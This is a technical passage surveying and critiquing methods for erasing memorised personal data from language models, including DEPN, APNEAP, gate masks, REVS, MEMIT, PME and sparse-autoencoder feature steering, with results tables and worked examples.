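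The edit lowered the average exposure of its 22 targets from 22.36 to 12.47, and none of them became more exposed. However, among all 93 memorised numbers, 6 became more exposed according to the results table (the text gives 3). Exposure also rose for 977 (3.6%) of the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised, although the average across all 27,357 fell slightly, from 8.62 to 8.28.

These counts include every increase, however small. Exposure depends on rank, so when one number moves down the model's list, the numbers below it move up, and some small increases are almost inevitable. It would be a serious harm if a previously safe number became easy to extract, but the counts don't show whether this happened. The experiment also has no random control, so we can't tell whether switching off privacy neurons causes more of these increases than switching off other neurons would.

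Wu, Dong and colleagues attribute the seesaw to two causes. One is that the developer knows about too few of the leaks. When they used all 93 memorised numbers to locate the neurons, none of the 93 became more exposed, and 842 of the other numbers did, down from 977. The original 22 were slightly less protected, with an average exposure of 13.64 after the edit instead of 12.47.

The other reason DEPN makes some memorised numbers more exposed and others less is that it edits too few neurons. Zeroing only about ten neurons made 36 of the 93 numbers more exposed and 25 less exposed. Zeroing more than 2,500 made none more exposed, but it badly damaged the model, almost doubling perplexity from 8.83 to 16.74.

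### Shifting activations instead of zeroing them

The proposed remedy, APNEAP (augmented privacy neuron editing via activation patching), addresses each cause separately. GPT-4 writes imitations of the known leaks to make up for those the developer doesn't know about, and APNEAP uses both the known leaks and the imitations to locate privacy neurons. APNEAP then shifts the neurons' activations instead of setting them to zero, so that the edit can cover more neurons.

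To calculate the shift, the researchers pair each private text with a harmless copy in which, for example, the phone number is 000-0000-000. They run both through the model, record the activations of the privacy neurons, and average the difference over all pairs to get a steering vector V. Whenever the model runs, APNEAP adds 10V to the activations of these neurons.

The paper defines V as the private activations minus the harmless ones. Adding V would push the model further towards the private text, so the sign is probably a misprint. In *SEA privacy*, djdumpling (2025) describes a re-implementation for a Yale course that instead subtracts the private activations from the harmless ones. In that re-implementation, random noise at the same locations suppressed leaks about as well as the steering vector, so the direction of the shift may not matter much.

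Zeroing a neuron removes its term aᵢvᵢ from the feed-forward layer's output, along with everything the neuron does for other text. Adding a constant c to the activation instead turns the term into aᵢvᵢ + cvᵢ, so the neuron still responds to every input as before, and the layer's output moves by the same fixed amount each time. This may be why shifting many neurons harms performance on ordinary text less than zeroing them does. But the neuron's response to the secret also remains, and anyone who has the edited model and knows the shift could subtract it.

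Wu, Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on the 93 memorised numbers:

| Edit | Neurons edited (more than) | Perplexity | Average exposure | Numbers less exposed / more exposed / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 10 | 8.75 | 15.92 | 25 / 36 / 32 |
| Zeroing | 200 | 9.61 | 14.26 | 59 / 20 / 14 |
| Zeroing | 400 | 9.87 | 11.85 | 83 / 6 / 4 |
| Zeroing | 2,500 | 16.74 | 8.18 | 91 / 0 / 2 |
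| Shifting | 400 | 9.92 | 9.23 | 88 / 3 / 2 |
| Shifting | 1,200 | 10.08 | 4.50 | 89 / 1 / 3 |
| Shifting | 2,500 | 10.20 | 2.71 | 91 / 0 / 2 |
| Shifting | 3,500 | 10.37 | 1.39 | 90 / 0 / 3 |

Perplexity before the edit was 8.83. The paper mostly gives the original average exposure as 16.13, but one table gives 18.13, which is more plausible. If the average were 16.13, the 71 numbers outside the target group would average 14.2, but each needed an exposure above 15 to count as memorised.

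With more than 2,500 neurons, shifting is clearly better than zeroing, as it lowers exposure further and does far less damage. The comparison is less certain at 400 neurons, because the table above gives a perplexity of 9.92 after shifting, about the same as after zeroing, while the paper's main results give 8.92 for what appears to be the same edit. The claim that APNEAP does almost no harm at that size depends on the 8.92 figure.

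The lowest exposures also suggest that the largest edits remove ordinary knowledge about phone numbers along with the memorised numbers. If a model ranked phone numbers at random, their average exposure would be 1.44 bits, so a model with an exposure of 1.39 no longer distinguishes plausible numbers from implausible ones. GPT-2 retrained on the emails without the private data still had an exposure of 3.44, perhaps because it had learned which area codes are common.

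APNEAP was less effective on email addresses, where it lowered MRR (on a scale from 0 to 100) from 88.47 to 71.55. The score was 84.83 with DEPN and 39.47 for the retrained model. An MRR of 71.55 is still high. If every token of an address ranked either first or very far down, more than 70% of the tokens would rank first. On medical reports with invented patient names, APNEAP lowered MRR from 82.77 to 64.39, compared with 51.68 for the retrained model. Wu, Dong and colleagues describe APNEAP's privacy results as comparable to retraining or even better, but in their main results the retrained model leaks less in all three tests.

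Most of the improvement over DEPN comes from shifting the activations. Adding GPT-4's imitations to DEPN lowered exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72 bits, and the number of entries that became more exposed from 6 to 4. Shifting alone lowered exposure to 9.44, with 3 entries more exposed. With both changes, exposure was 9.23 and none of the 93 became more exposed. These results cover only the memorised numbers, though, and most of the increases under DEPN were among the 27,357 others. Without a count for that group, we can't yet say that APNEAP has solved the seesaw.

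### Learning which neurons to switch off

Attribution ranks neurons individually, but the edit switches off a whole set. Chen and colleagues search for the set directly by training a gate m for every neuron while the model's own weights stay fixed. A gate value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and 0 switches it off. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* by Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also proposes muting neurons as an alternative to unlearning methods that tune all of a model's parameters.

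Training works by making small adjustments, which is impossible with a switch that can only be on or off. Chen and colleagues therefore use what is known as a hard concrete gate. Each gate has one trainable number, α. At every training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/τ)

m = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The constant τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The constants γ, slightly below 0, and ζ, slightly above 1, stretch the range of s, and the second formula cuts off whatever falls outside 0 to 1. If γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, for example, the gate is fully closed whenever s is below 0.083 and fully open whenever s is above 0.917. In between, m changes smoothly, so training can adjust α. A large α keeps the gate open most of the time and a small α keeps it mostly closed. After training, the random part is dropped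 and each gate gets the fixed value

m = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

Random gates may help when neurons can substitute for each other, as in the earlier example, where removing either of two neurons alone had little effect. During training, the gate on one of them will sometimes close by chance, which reveals the other's effect on the secret.

Two opposed losses train the gates in turn. (A loss is a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible.) The first is the log-probability of the personal data,

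L₁ = Σ log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), summed over the tokens of personal data

and reducing it makes those tokens less likely. The second is the ordinary training loss,

L₂ = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), summed over all tokens

which rewards the model for predicting text well. Chen and colleagues call this adversarial training, although there is no second network as in many methods of that name. As written, L₂ also includes the personal data, so it rewards the model for predicting the very tokens that L₁ is meant to suppress. The effect is probably small if personal data makes up only a small part of the text.

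The gates could still satisfy L₁ by switching off a large part of the model. A third term discourages this:

R = −(1/N) Σᵢ σ(log αᵢ − τ log(−γ/ζ))

Here N is the number of gates, and each term in the sum is the probability that a gate is at least partly open. Because of the minus sign, R is lowest when as many gates as possible are open. Training adds ηR to both losses, so a larger η switches off fewer neurons.

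Chen and colleagues tested their masks on two GPT-Neo models. The table gives memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, before and after they switched off the neurons:

| Data | Model | Personal data | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 125 million parameters | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Enron | 1.3 billion | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |
| European court cases | 125 million | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
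| European court cases | 1.3 billion | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |

Extraction likelihood on Enron also fell, from 12.1% to 0.9% in the smaller model and from 10.7% to 1.3% in the larger one. The mask clearly affects personal data much more than other text, but a loss of 3 to 9 percentage points on general text is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' description of the model's performance as unaffected. The larger Enron model also still predicted more than one in six personal-data tokens correctly.

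On the court cases, Chen and colleagues varied η to see how many neurons, in both the attention and feed-forward layers, they needed to switch off. Accuracy on personal data came close to zero only when the mask covered about 3.5% of these neurons, but accuracy on general text began to decline above 2%. Removing nearly all recall of the personal data therefore meant switching off neurons that the model needs for other text. They chose η = 5 as a compromise.

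The masks also seem to find neurons for kinds of data more than for individual records. When Chen and colleagues trained masks on two different sets of dates, the selected neurons overlapped heavily. The overlap between categories, such as dates and people's names, was much lower. The researchers take this as evidence that privacy neurons are specific, which is true of categories. But the neurons shared by two unrelated sets of dates probably help the model write dates in general, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single record deleted.

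A mask trained to suppress personal data can succeed by blocking names and dates of every kind, so its success doesn't prove that the chosen neurons stored anyone's record. The paper compares the mask with other defences, but not with a random mask of the same size. Checking whether the masked model can still copy a new name from the prompt would be even more useful than adding one.

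## Rewriting neurons' weights instead of switching them off

Most neurons contribute to many outputs. A neuron that raises the score of "kestrel" after Ilse Varkonda's name may also help the model write about birds of prey, and zeroing it removes both contributions. A gentler option is to leave the activation aᵢ alone and change the output vector vᵢ. The neuron still fires on the same inputs but adds something different to the residual stream. Unlike APNEAP's shift, this edit changes the stored weights.

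Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compared zeroing with rewriting on OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They used 634 passages from books and web pages that the model reproduces almost word for word. These are general text, not personal data. For each passage they chose about five neurons and either zeroed or rewrote their output vectors. They then generated 21 continuations from the original prompt and counted the passage as recoverable if any of them came close to the original:

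| Edit | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the chosen neurons | 24.5% |
| Zeroing the same neurons | 71.9% |
| Rewriting random neurons | 100% |

Zeroing probably fails so often because five neurons contribute only part of a token's score. If a neuron adds to that score, the rewriting rule's target is an output vector that subtracts from it 20 times as strongly, so one rewritten neuron can outweigh several others that still promote the token. This explains why rewriting works better, but it also means a passage can disappear from the output while much of what produced it remains in the network.

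The random control is less strict than it looks. The size of each requested change depends on how strongly the neuron already favours or disfavours the token, and a random neuron usually does neither strongly. The random neurons received the same number of edits, but those edits were probably smaller.

### How REVS chooses what to edit

REVS, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, removes one token at a time and targets only the two rarest tokens of each secret. It estimates rarity from the token's number in the vocabulary, since common tokens tend to have low numbers. In the paper's example, lewis.david@email.com consists of the tokens "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com". REVS ignores the domain, which is easy to guess, and selects "wis" (number 49,143) and "avid" (15,567). On email addresses that GPT-J had memorised, targeting the rarest tokens gave an efficacy of 96.1 out of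 100, compared with 67.7 for the most frequent tokens.

REVS then runs the model on a prompt that leads to the secret. It multiplies the output of each feed-forward layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score, and edits the layer only if the target token ranks high. In Llama-3-8B, the cutoff is roughly the top 750 of 128,256 tokens.

Within such a layer, REVS selects the 1,000 neurons with the highest activations. It rewrites them one at a time, starting with the one whose output vector ranks the target highest, until the target ranks low enough in the layer's output. It stops early if it reaches a limit, which was 130 neurons per layer for social security numbers and 45 for email addresses.

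Ashuach and colleagues compared REVS's way of choosing neurons with simpler ones on GPT-J's memorised addresses, using the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity. Choosing by activation and token score together, as REVS does, scored 75.2, compared with 68.8 for activation alone, 22.4 for token score alone, and 0 for random neurons. Gradient attribution, the approach behind DEPN, scored 71.1, only slightly below REVS's method.

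### One edit on four tokens

To rewrite a neuron with output vector n, REVS first calculates its scores for the whole vocabulary, s = Un, where each row of U is the unembedding vector of one token. It replaces the target's score with a low number and leaves the others alone. It then needs an output vector that produces these new scores, and finds the closest one with the pseudo-inverse of U:

n* = U†s, where U† = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

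Suppose that a model has only four tokens and vectors of three numbers, and that a neuron has the output vector (5, 4, −6). We ask for a "kestrel" score of −3:

| Token | Row of U | Score before | Requested score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kestrel | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| office | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| falcon | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | −6 | −6 | −4 |

The new output vector is (−1, 6, −4). With an activation of 2, the neuron used to add 10 to the score of "kestrel" and now subtracts 2. Its contribution is still higher for "office" than for "falcon", and higher for "falcon" than for "the". Zeroing the neuron would have erased these differences. But the edit also shifted the other three scores by 2 points each, which unintentionally lowered the score of "falcon".

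These side effects are unavoidable because a vector with three entries cannot produce every possible set of four scores. The pseudo-inverse finds the vector with the smallest total squared error, which here lowers the "kestrel" score by 6 points, three quarters of the 8 requested. Across a vocabulary, these shares add up to the number of entries in the vector (4 × ¾ = 3 in the example), so the average share is the number of entries divided by the number of tokens. This is about 8% in OLMo-7B, which has 4,096 entries per vector and 50,304 token scores, and about 3% in Llama-3-8B.

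REVS compensates for this by repeating the step. It starts with a requested score of −10. After each round, it multiplies the requested score by 1.3 if the target still ranks too high among the neuron's scores, or by 0.8 if the target has fallen too far, until the target is at about rank 105,000. In the example, two more rounds starting from −3 would put "kestrel" last. Hakimi and colleagues make each change in one step, and their results depend heavily on the share. In an earlier version of their edit, all 28 passages with a share below 5% remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a share of at least 20%.

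Ashuach and colleagues also tried zeroing neurons to remove email addresses memorised by GPT-J. Zeroing five neurons gave an efficacy of 73.8 but a specificity of 0, so the model lost every address it was meant to keep. Zeroing one gave an efficacy of 6.8 and a specificity of 31.9. The paper does not make clear whether these counts apply to each layer and token, which would make the total much larger. The same table lists 81.1 and 87.1 for REVS, but those figures match the paper's results for extraction attacks and were probably included by mistake. The main results for this model and data are an efficacy of 97.2 and a specificity of 69.0. REVS does much better than zeroing on either pair of figures. The researchers zeroed neurons that REVS had selected, so its advantage seems to come from the edit rather than the choice of neurons.

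### Results on planted and organic memories

The main tests used three kinds of data. Ashuach and colleagues planted invented social security numbers by fine-tuning, and they also collected email addresses and web addresses that the models had memorised during pretraining. They call the pretrained memories organic. In the table, efficacy is the average capped rank score with k = 100, multiplied by 100, and specificity is the percentage of other memorised items that the model still reproduces:

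| Model | Data | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Planted social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Organic email addresses (205) | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Organic web addresses (203) | 78.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-J | Planted social security numbers | 99.95 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J | Organic email addresses (288) | 97.2 | 69.0 |

REVS's efficacy score of 59.7 is an average, not the percentage of addresses removed. It could come from addresses whose best-hidden token typically ranks about 60th, or from a mixture in which some addresses are well hidden and others are still the model's first choice. An attacker would find the mixture far more useful.

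On Llama-3-8B's email addresses, three rival methods had higher efficacy than REVS, up to 69.8, but their specificity was only 20 to 25. Constrained fine-tuning, which makes small changes to the feed-forward weights to lower the probability of the target tokens, came closest to REVS overall, with an efficacy of 53.0 and a specificity of 49.3.

General ability changed little. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B fell from 61.05 to 60.87 after the edit for social security numbers and from 62.17 to 61.77 after the email edit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the email edit lowered the score by half a point, but the edit for social security numbers lowered it from 47.8 to 44.2. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that the larger drop occurred because the targets were numbers. The same number tokens appear in social security numbers and in sums, so an edit that makes neurons suppress them could easily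 disturb arithmetic.

REVS also edits more than a few neurons per secret. The test removed 20 social security numbers with two tokens each. REVS could rewrite up to 130 neurons per token in every layer, or up to 5,200 rewrites in a single layer, although some neurons may have been rewritten more than once.

Organic memories are not always harder to edit than planted ones. On GPT-J, efficacy and specificity are nearly the same for both. On Llama-3-8B, the drop from 98.9 to 59.7 looks like evidence that planted memories are easier to remove. If that were true across models, it would cast doubt on most neuron-editing experiments, which plant their data.

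The two tests also differ in the kind of data they use, since all the planted items are numbers and all the organic ones are addresses. Ashuach and colleagues could not separate the effect of the kind of data from that of its origin, because Llama-3-8B completed none of the 357 phone numbers they found in their sample of training text. The email test also removed 50 items, compared with 20 in the other test, and REVS gets worse on organic data as the number of items rises.

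The settings also differed on Llama-3-8B, where REVS could edit almost three times as many neurons per layer for social security numbers as for email addresses. On GPT-J they were the same. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best balance. Stronger edits could raise efficacy on email addresses to nearly 100 but would reduce specificity, so the low figure of 59.7 is partly a result of that choice. The planted numbers required little compromise, because REVS could remove the targets almost completely and still keep most of the others. Llama-3-8B's organic addresses seem to share more of the neurons that REVS edits, which a developer who tested only planted numbers would have missed.

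The organic addresses are also unusual. They come from 15,000 passages that another model, GPT-Neo, had already reproduced word for word, and many of the paper's examples are copyright notices from open-source software, which appear in many files. After the edit, the model often writes a different address built from the same person's name. If that person has such an address, the edit has replaced one leak with another, and the efficacy score would not show it.

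REVS had mixed results in an independent test by Hakimi and colleagues, who ran it on their 634 passages and targeted one token in each. It made about 376 rewrites per passage and left 32.0% of the passages recoverable, compared with 24.5% for their own method, which made at most five rewrites per passage. But REVS did less damage elsewhere. In other contexts where the original model had correctly predicted the target token, REVS spoiled 4.1% of the predictions and their method spoiled 19.3%. After 100 edits in a row, perplexity had risen from 16.6 by 2.1 with REVS and by an average of 52.9 with their method. A small number of rewrites therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect, since each one can be large. On three other models, REVS also left fewer passages recoverable than their method did.

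### Treating a layer as a memory

REVS edits neurons individually, while other methods change a layer's whole output matrix (FF2 in the earlier formula) at once. The best known of these is MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues designed to change thousands of facts, such as where someone lives.

MEMIT builds on the lookup-table view of the feed-forward layer. The list of activations that enters FF2 is a key k, and the output FF2·k is the value that the layer returns for it. To change a fact, MEMIT takes the key at the last token of the subject's name, for example at "Varkonda", and calculates a new value that would lead the model to the new answer. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give the resulting change to the matrix as

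Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K is the key of one fact in the batch, and the matching column of R is the difference between that fact's new value and its current one. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, usually a sample of Wikipedia, and keeps the edit from disturbing them.

If a batch contains one fact, k has length 1, and C is 0.25 times the identity matrix, the formula reduces to Δ = rkᵀ/1.25. The layer's output for k then moves by 80% of the requested difference r. For another key of length 1 whose dot product with k is 0.5, the output moves by 40% of r, and for a key at right angles to k it doesn't move. A larger C would make these changes smaller.

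Column i of Δ is the change to neuron i's output vector. In this example, every neuron's output vector moves in the direction r, in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired on the prompt. MEMIT therefore makes small changes to all the output vectors, while REVS makes large changes to a few of them. In practice, C also limits changes along patterns of activation that are common in ordinary text.

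### Private Memorization Editing

MEMIT needs a subject, but leaked text does not always have one. For example, the prompt "Send your decision to" contains no name that leads to the address. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the key from the end of the prompt. Its method, PME, has four steps.

Ruzzetti and colleagues first tested which personal data the model leaks. They collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from the Pile. They gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that preceded each item and had it generate 100 more with greedy decoding. They counted an item as memorised if the output contained it exactly.

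PME then prepares a harmless replacement, such as mail@domain.com for an email address or phone_number for a phone number. It uses gradient descent to find a final state x* from which the model would write this replacement after the original 200-token prompt.

The third step divides x* among the layers. MEMIT edits a few layers chosen in advance, but PME edits nearly all of them and gives each a weight. If xˡ is the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer l, and xᴸ is the state at the last layer, the weight is proportional to

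(xˡ · xᴸ) / ‖xᴸ‖²

and PME rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. As written, this formula gives a layer credit for everything below it, so a late layer that adds nothing can still receive a large weight. A later description by the same group uses each layer's own output instead, which would avoid the problem.

Finally, PME sets each layer's target output for the prompt's key to that layer's share of x*, and calculates the change to FF2 with the same formula as MEMIT. It does not rank neurons or look for where the secret is stored. Ruzzetti and colleagues defend this by citing earlier research in which localisation did not help in choosing better edits.

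### Leakage and utility

The table gives the number of items that each model leaked in response to 200-token prompts. The researchers ran MEMIT with the person's name as the subject and the same harmless replacements:

| Model | Data | Before | After PME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Email addresses | 179 | 0 | 1 |
| | Phone numbers | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| | Web addresses | 75 | 16 | 11 |
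| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Email addresses | 286 | 1 | 1 |
| | Phone numbers | 74 | 2 | 3 |
| | Web addresses | 106 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-J | Email addresses | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| | Phone numbers | 161 | 5 | 1 |
| | Web addresses | 168 | 2 | 16 |

Both methods stop nearly all leaks of email addresses and phone numbers. Ruzzetti and colleagues also edited all three kinds of data in GPT-J together. Across the three prompt lengths, a total of 5 leaks remained after PME and 20 after MEMIT. Their summary gives 2,655 leaks before the edit, but their detailed counts add up to 2,179. Most items in the lower total are counted more than once because they leaked at several prompt lengths.

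These are strong results for memories from pretraining, although a test with greedy decoding is easy to pass. Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked for new leaks after the joint edit. With 200-token prompts, the edited model generated 56 new items, none of them correct, so there was no sign of the privacy seesaw. After MEMIT, it generated 376 new items, one of them correct.

The joint edit barely affected general benchmarks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to 10.89, and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests stayed the same. The clearest loss was on one version of Lambada, where perplexity rose from 5.96 to 6.48.

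The researchers also gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote before and after the edit. They measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and gives a score from 0 to 1. PME scored about 0.90 after the joint edit, while MEMIT scored 0.81 on books and 0.84 on Wikipedia.

However, the edit changes ordinary output more than the similarity score suggests. When Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced the layer weights with a constant and raised it far too high, similarity fell only to about 0.65 and then stayed there. Two texts would score about this much if they shared their first 100 of 150 tokens and nothing else, so the comparison probably includes the prompt. If so, a score of 0.90 means that only about 70% of the newly written text is the same, though a different continuation isn't necessarily worse.

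With a constant weight of 0.2 for every layer, similarity was between 0.90 and 0.93, about the same as with PME's calculated weights. The paper does not report how much the model leaked with constant weights, so we can't tell whether calculating the weights makes PME more effective. It also includes no comparison with an edit of equal size in a random direction.

### A follow-up on Italian email addresses

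The same group later applied PME to Velvet-2B, an English and Italian model from the company Almawave, in *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing* (Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues). They searched part of the model's Italian training data and found 83 prompts of 50 tokens, 380 of 100 and 34 of 200 that made it reveal an email address. They edited the model separately for each prompt length.

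When they ran these prompts again before the edit, about 10% no longer produced the address, probably because the model processes prompts in batches and its output can change slightly with the composition of the batch. After PME, the number of leaks fell from 75 to between 7 and 9 for the 50-token prompts and from 341 to between 12 and 16 for the 100-token prompts, but only from 31 to 16 or 17 for the 200-token prompts.

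Xompero and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small number of 200-token prompts. A small sample makes the rate less certain, but it doesn't explain why half the leaks survived, since fewer edits should be easier to make. PME removed nearly all leaks at this length in the earlier study, so it may not work equally well on every model.

The ranges above come from three versions of the matrix C, calculated from Italian text, English text or both. The choice made little difference to leakage, but C protects only the kind of text used to calculate it, so the English C weakened the model's Italian. After the edit for 100-token prompts, accuracy on the Italian version of Lambada fell from 45.2% to 42.1% with the English C and stayed at 45.2% with the other two.

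### What each method needs to know

REVS and PME both need the exact secret and a prompt that makes the model reveal it, so neither can protect someone whose data the developer has not yet found. In a deletion request, Ilse Varkonda can tell the developer her address, but she won't know which training documents contained it. A prompt with only her name would rarely be enough to reveal the leak, as Huang and colleagues found.

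PME depends more on the training data than REVS does, because it uses the 200 tokens that preceded the secret there. Ruzzetti and colleagues argue that this is no obstacle for a model's owner, but it is for a company that uses an open model with undisclosed training data. PME also needs a replacement for the secret and a sample of ordinary text for C. REVS needs neither, and it can use any prompt that leads to the secret. In the test on social security numbers, REVS edited each number using one prompt, and the number also became much harder to obtain with four other prompts.

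The published results don't show which method is better, even though both teams tested organic email addresses in GPT-J. Ruzzetti and colleagues counted exact leaks, while Ashuach and colleagues measured how far the tokens had dropped in rank. Ruzzetti and colleagues also used PME to edit every leak they had found, which left no memorised items for measuring specificity. With REVS, GPT-J lost 31% of the addresses it was supposed to keep, and it may well lose as many with PME. A fair comparison would edit half of the 537 addresses with each method and count how many of the rest survive.

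The MEMIT results are also hard to compare. Ashuach and colleagues used a modified MEMIT that lowers the probability of the target tokens without writing a replacement and treats the end of the prompt as the subject. On planted social security numbers in GPT-J, this version did about as well as REVS, with an efficacy of 98.5 and a specificity of 84.2. On Llama-3-8B, those scores were 30.7 and 22.7. But they edited layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and only layer 3 in Llama-3-8B, so some of REVS's large lead on Llama-3-8B may come from how they set up MEMIT.

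A developer who releases the edited weights may reveal whose data the edit removed. Sun and colleagues identified over 99% of the edited names in one test on a Llama model by comparing its weights before and after the edit, but they needed a list of candidates that included those names. They tested MEMIT and two related methods, and PME calculates its changes with the same formula.

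## Suppressing features and directions found with sparse autoencoders

Zeroing a neuron and rewriting its output vector are both ways to edit individual neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Another approach is to edit features, which are directions in the model's activations that ideally each stand for one concept. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the language model's activations.

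### From coordinates to features

Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as a sum. An activation vector x with n entries is

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the coefficients c are zero for any one token.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries and the model represents email addresses by the direction (1, 0), phone numbers by (−0.5, 0.87) and birds of prey by (−0.5, −0.87). All three directions use the first entry, so zeroing it to stop email addresses would also distort the other two. Suppose a text about kestrels has the vector (−1, −1.73), twice the bird direction. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, −1 and 2. If we keep only the largest, we correctly recover birds of prey with a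 strength of 2, and an edit to the email direction doesn't affect this text.

A top-k sparse autoencoder does the same with directions that it has to learn. For an activation vector a, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b, calculates a score for each feature, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, one for each feature, in proportion to z. Training minimises the squared error

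L = ‖a − â‖²

Because only k features can be active at a time, the autoencoder has to find directions that rebuild each activation from a few parts. Some features stop firing during training. To revive them, researchers often add a second loss, ‖e − ê‖², where e = a − â is the remaining error and ê is a reconstruction of e from inactive features only.

These losses don't guarantee that a learned feature matches a concept the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors with 100 entries, built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k type recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is a bad sign for removing one person's data, because an address that occurs in a handful of documents is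 a very rare feature. An autoencoder is much more likely to learn a feature for email addresses in general than one for kestrel83@brackmoor.example.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

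### PrivacyScalpel

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to stop Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, both fine-tuned on the Enron emails, from leaking email addresses.

They first chose a layer by training a probe on each one. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the average residual-stream vector of a text and predicts whether the text contains an email address. The training set had 41,952 texts from the Pile, half of which contained an address. In Gemma, layer 9 gave the best accuracy, 94.7%, but the worst of the 26 layers reached 91.5%, so probe accuracy is a weak basis for choosing a layer.

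Frikha and colleagues also replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without suppressing any features. Leakage stayed at 5.15% when they did this in layer 9 but fell to 3.27% in layer 20. They take this to mean that email features are less prominent in layer 20. Reconstruction error would explain the fall just as well. If that is the cause, the error removed more than a third of the leakage without targeting personal data.

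The researchers then trained the autoencoder on layer 9, using about a billion tokens of the Pile. It turns the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma's residual stream into 65,536 features, of which 512 can be active at once. To find the features connected with email addresses, they ran 1,538 Enron texts through the model and ranked the features by their activation from the start of the address onwards.

They then tried two kinds of edit. One sets the top-ranked features to zero. The other adds a steering vector to the features, much as APNEAP does with neurons:

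z′ = z + αv

Here v points towards text with email addresses and α is negative. Frikha and colleagues obtained v either from the weights of a probe, trained on all the features or only the top-ranked ones, or from the difference between the average features of texts with and without an email address. Both kinds of edit apply only to the last token at each generation step, and steering changes only features that are already active.

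### Results on 13,200 prompts

The test combined 3,300 names with four prompts, such as "The email address of [name] is". Before any edit, the correct address followed 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or 680 of them. Utility is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge. Frikha and colleagues also made each kind of edit directly on the 2,304 coordinates, without an autoencoder:

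| Edit in Gemma-2-2B | Leakage, features | Utility, features | Leakage, coordinates | Utility, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| Zeroing 100 | 3.72% | 58.54 | 4.58% | 58.10 |
| Zeroing 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| Zeroing 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Steering by probe, α = −300 | 0.00% | 57.96 | 0.02% | 56.68 |
| Steering by top-feature probe, α = −300 | 0.00% | 58.19 | 0.03% | 58.07 |
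| Steering by mean difference, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |

With 2,000 features zeroed, a single prompt still produced the right address, and utility fell by half a point. Zeroing 2,000 coordinates stopped as many leaks but cost 3.4 points. Frikha and colleagues conclude that features are a better unit for editing than neurons. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not the feed-forward neurons that DEPN edits.)

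But the comparison is uneven, because 2,000 is 3% of the features and 87% of the coordinates. The 3% figure is also a little misleading, because no more than 512 features are active at any token. The 2,000 features were chosen for their strength on email addresses, so they may include most of those that are active when the model is about to write an email address.

Steering gives a more balanced comparison, and the autoencoder's advantage is much smaller there. With the top-feature probe, utility was 58.19 with the autoencoder and 58.07 without it, and leakage was 0.00% and 0.03% respectively. With the mean difference, the edit without the autoencoder kept more utility. Results on Llama-2-7B were also mixed. Steering by probe at α = −20 stopped all leaks in both versions, with a utility of 65.3 on autoencoder features and 63.9 on coordinates.

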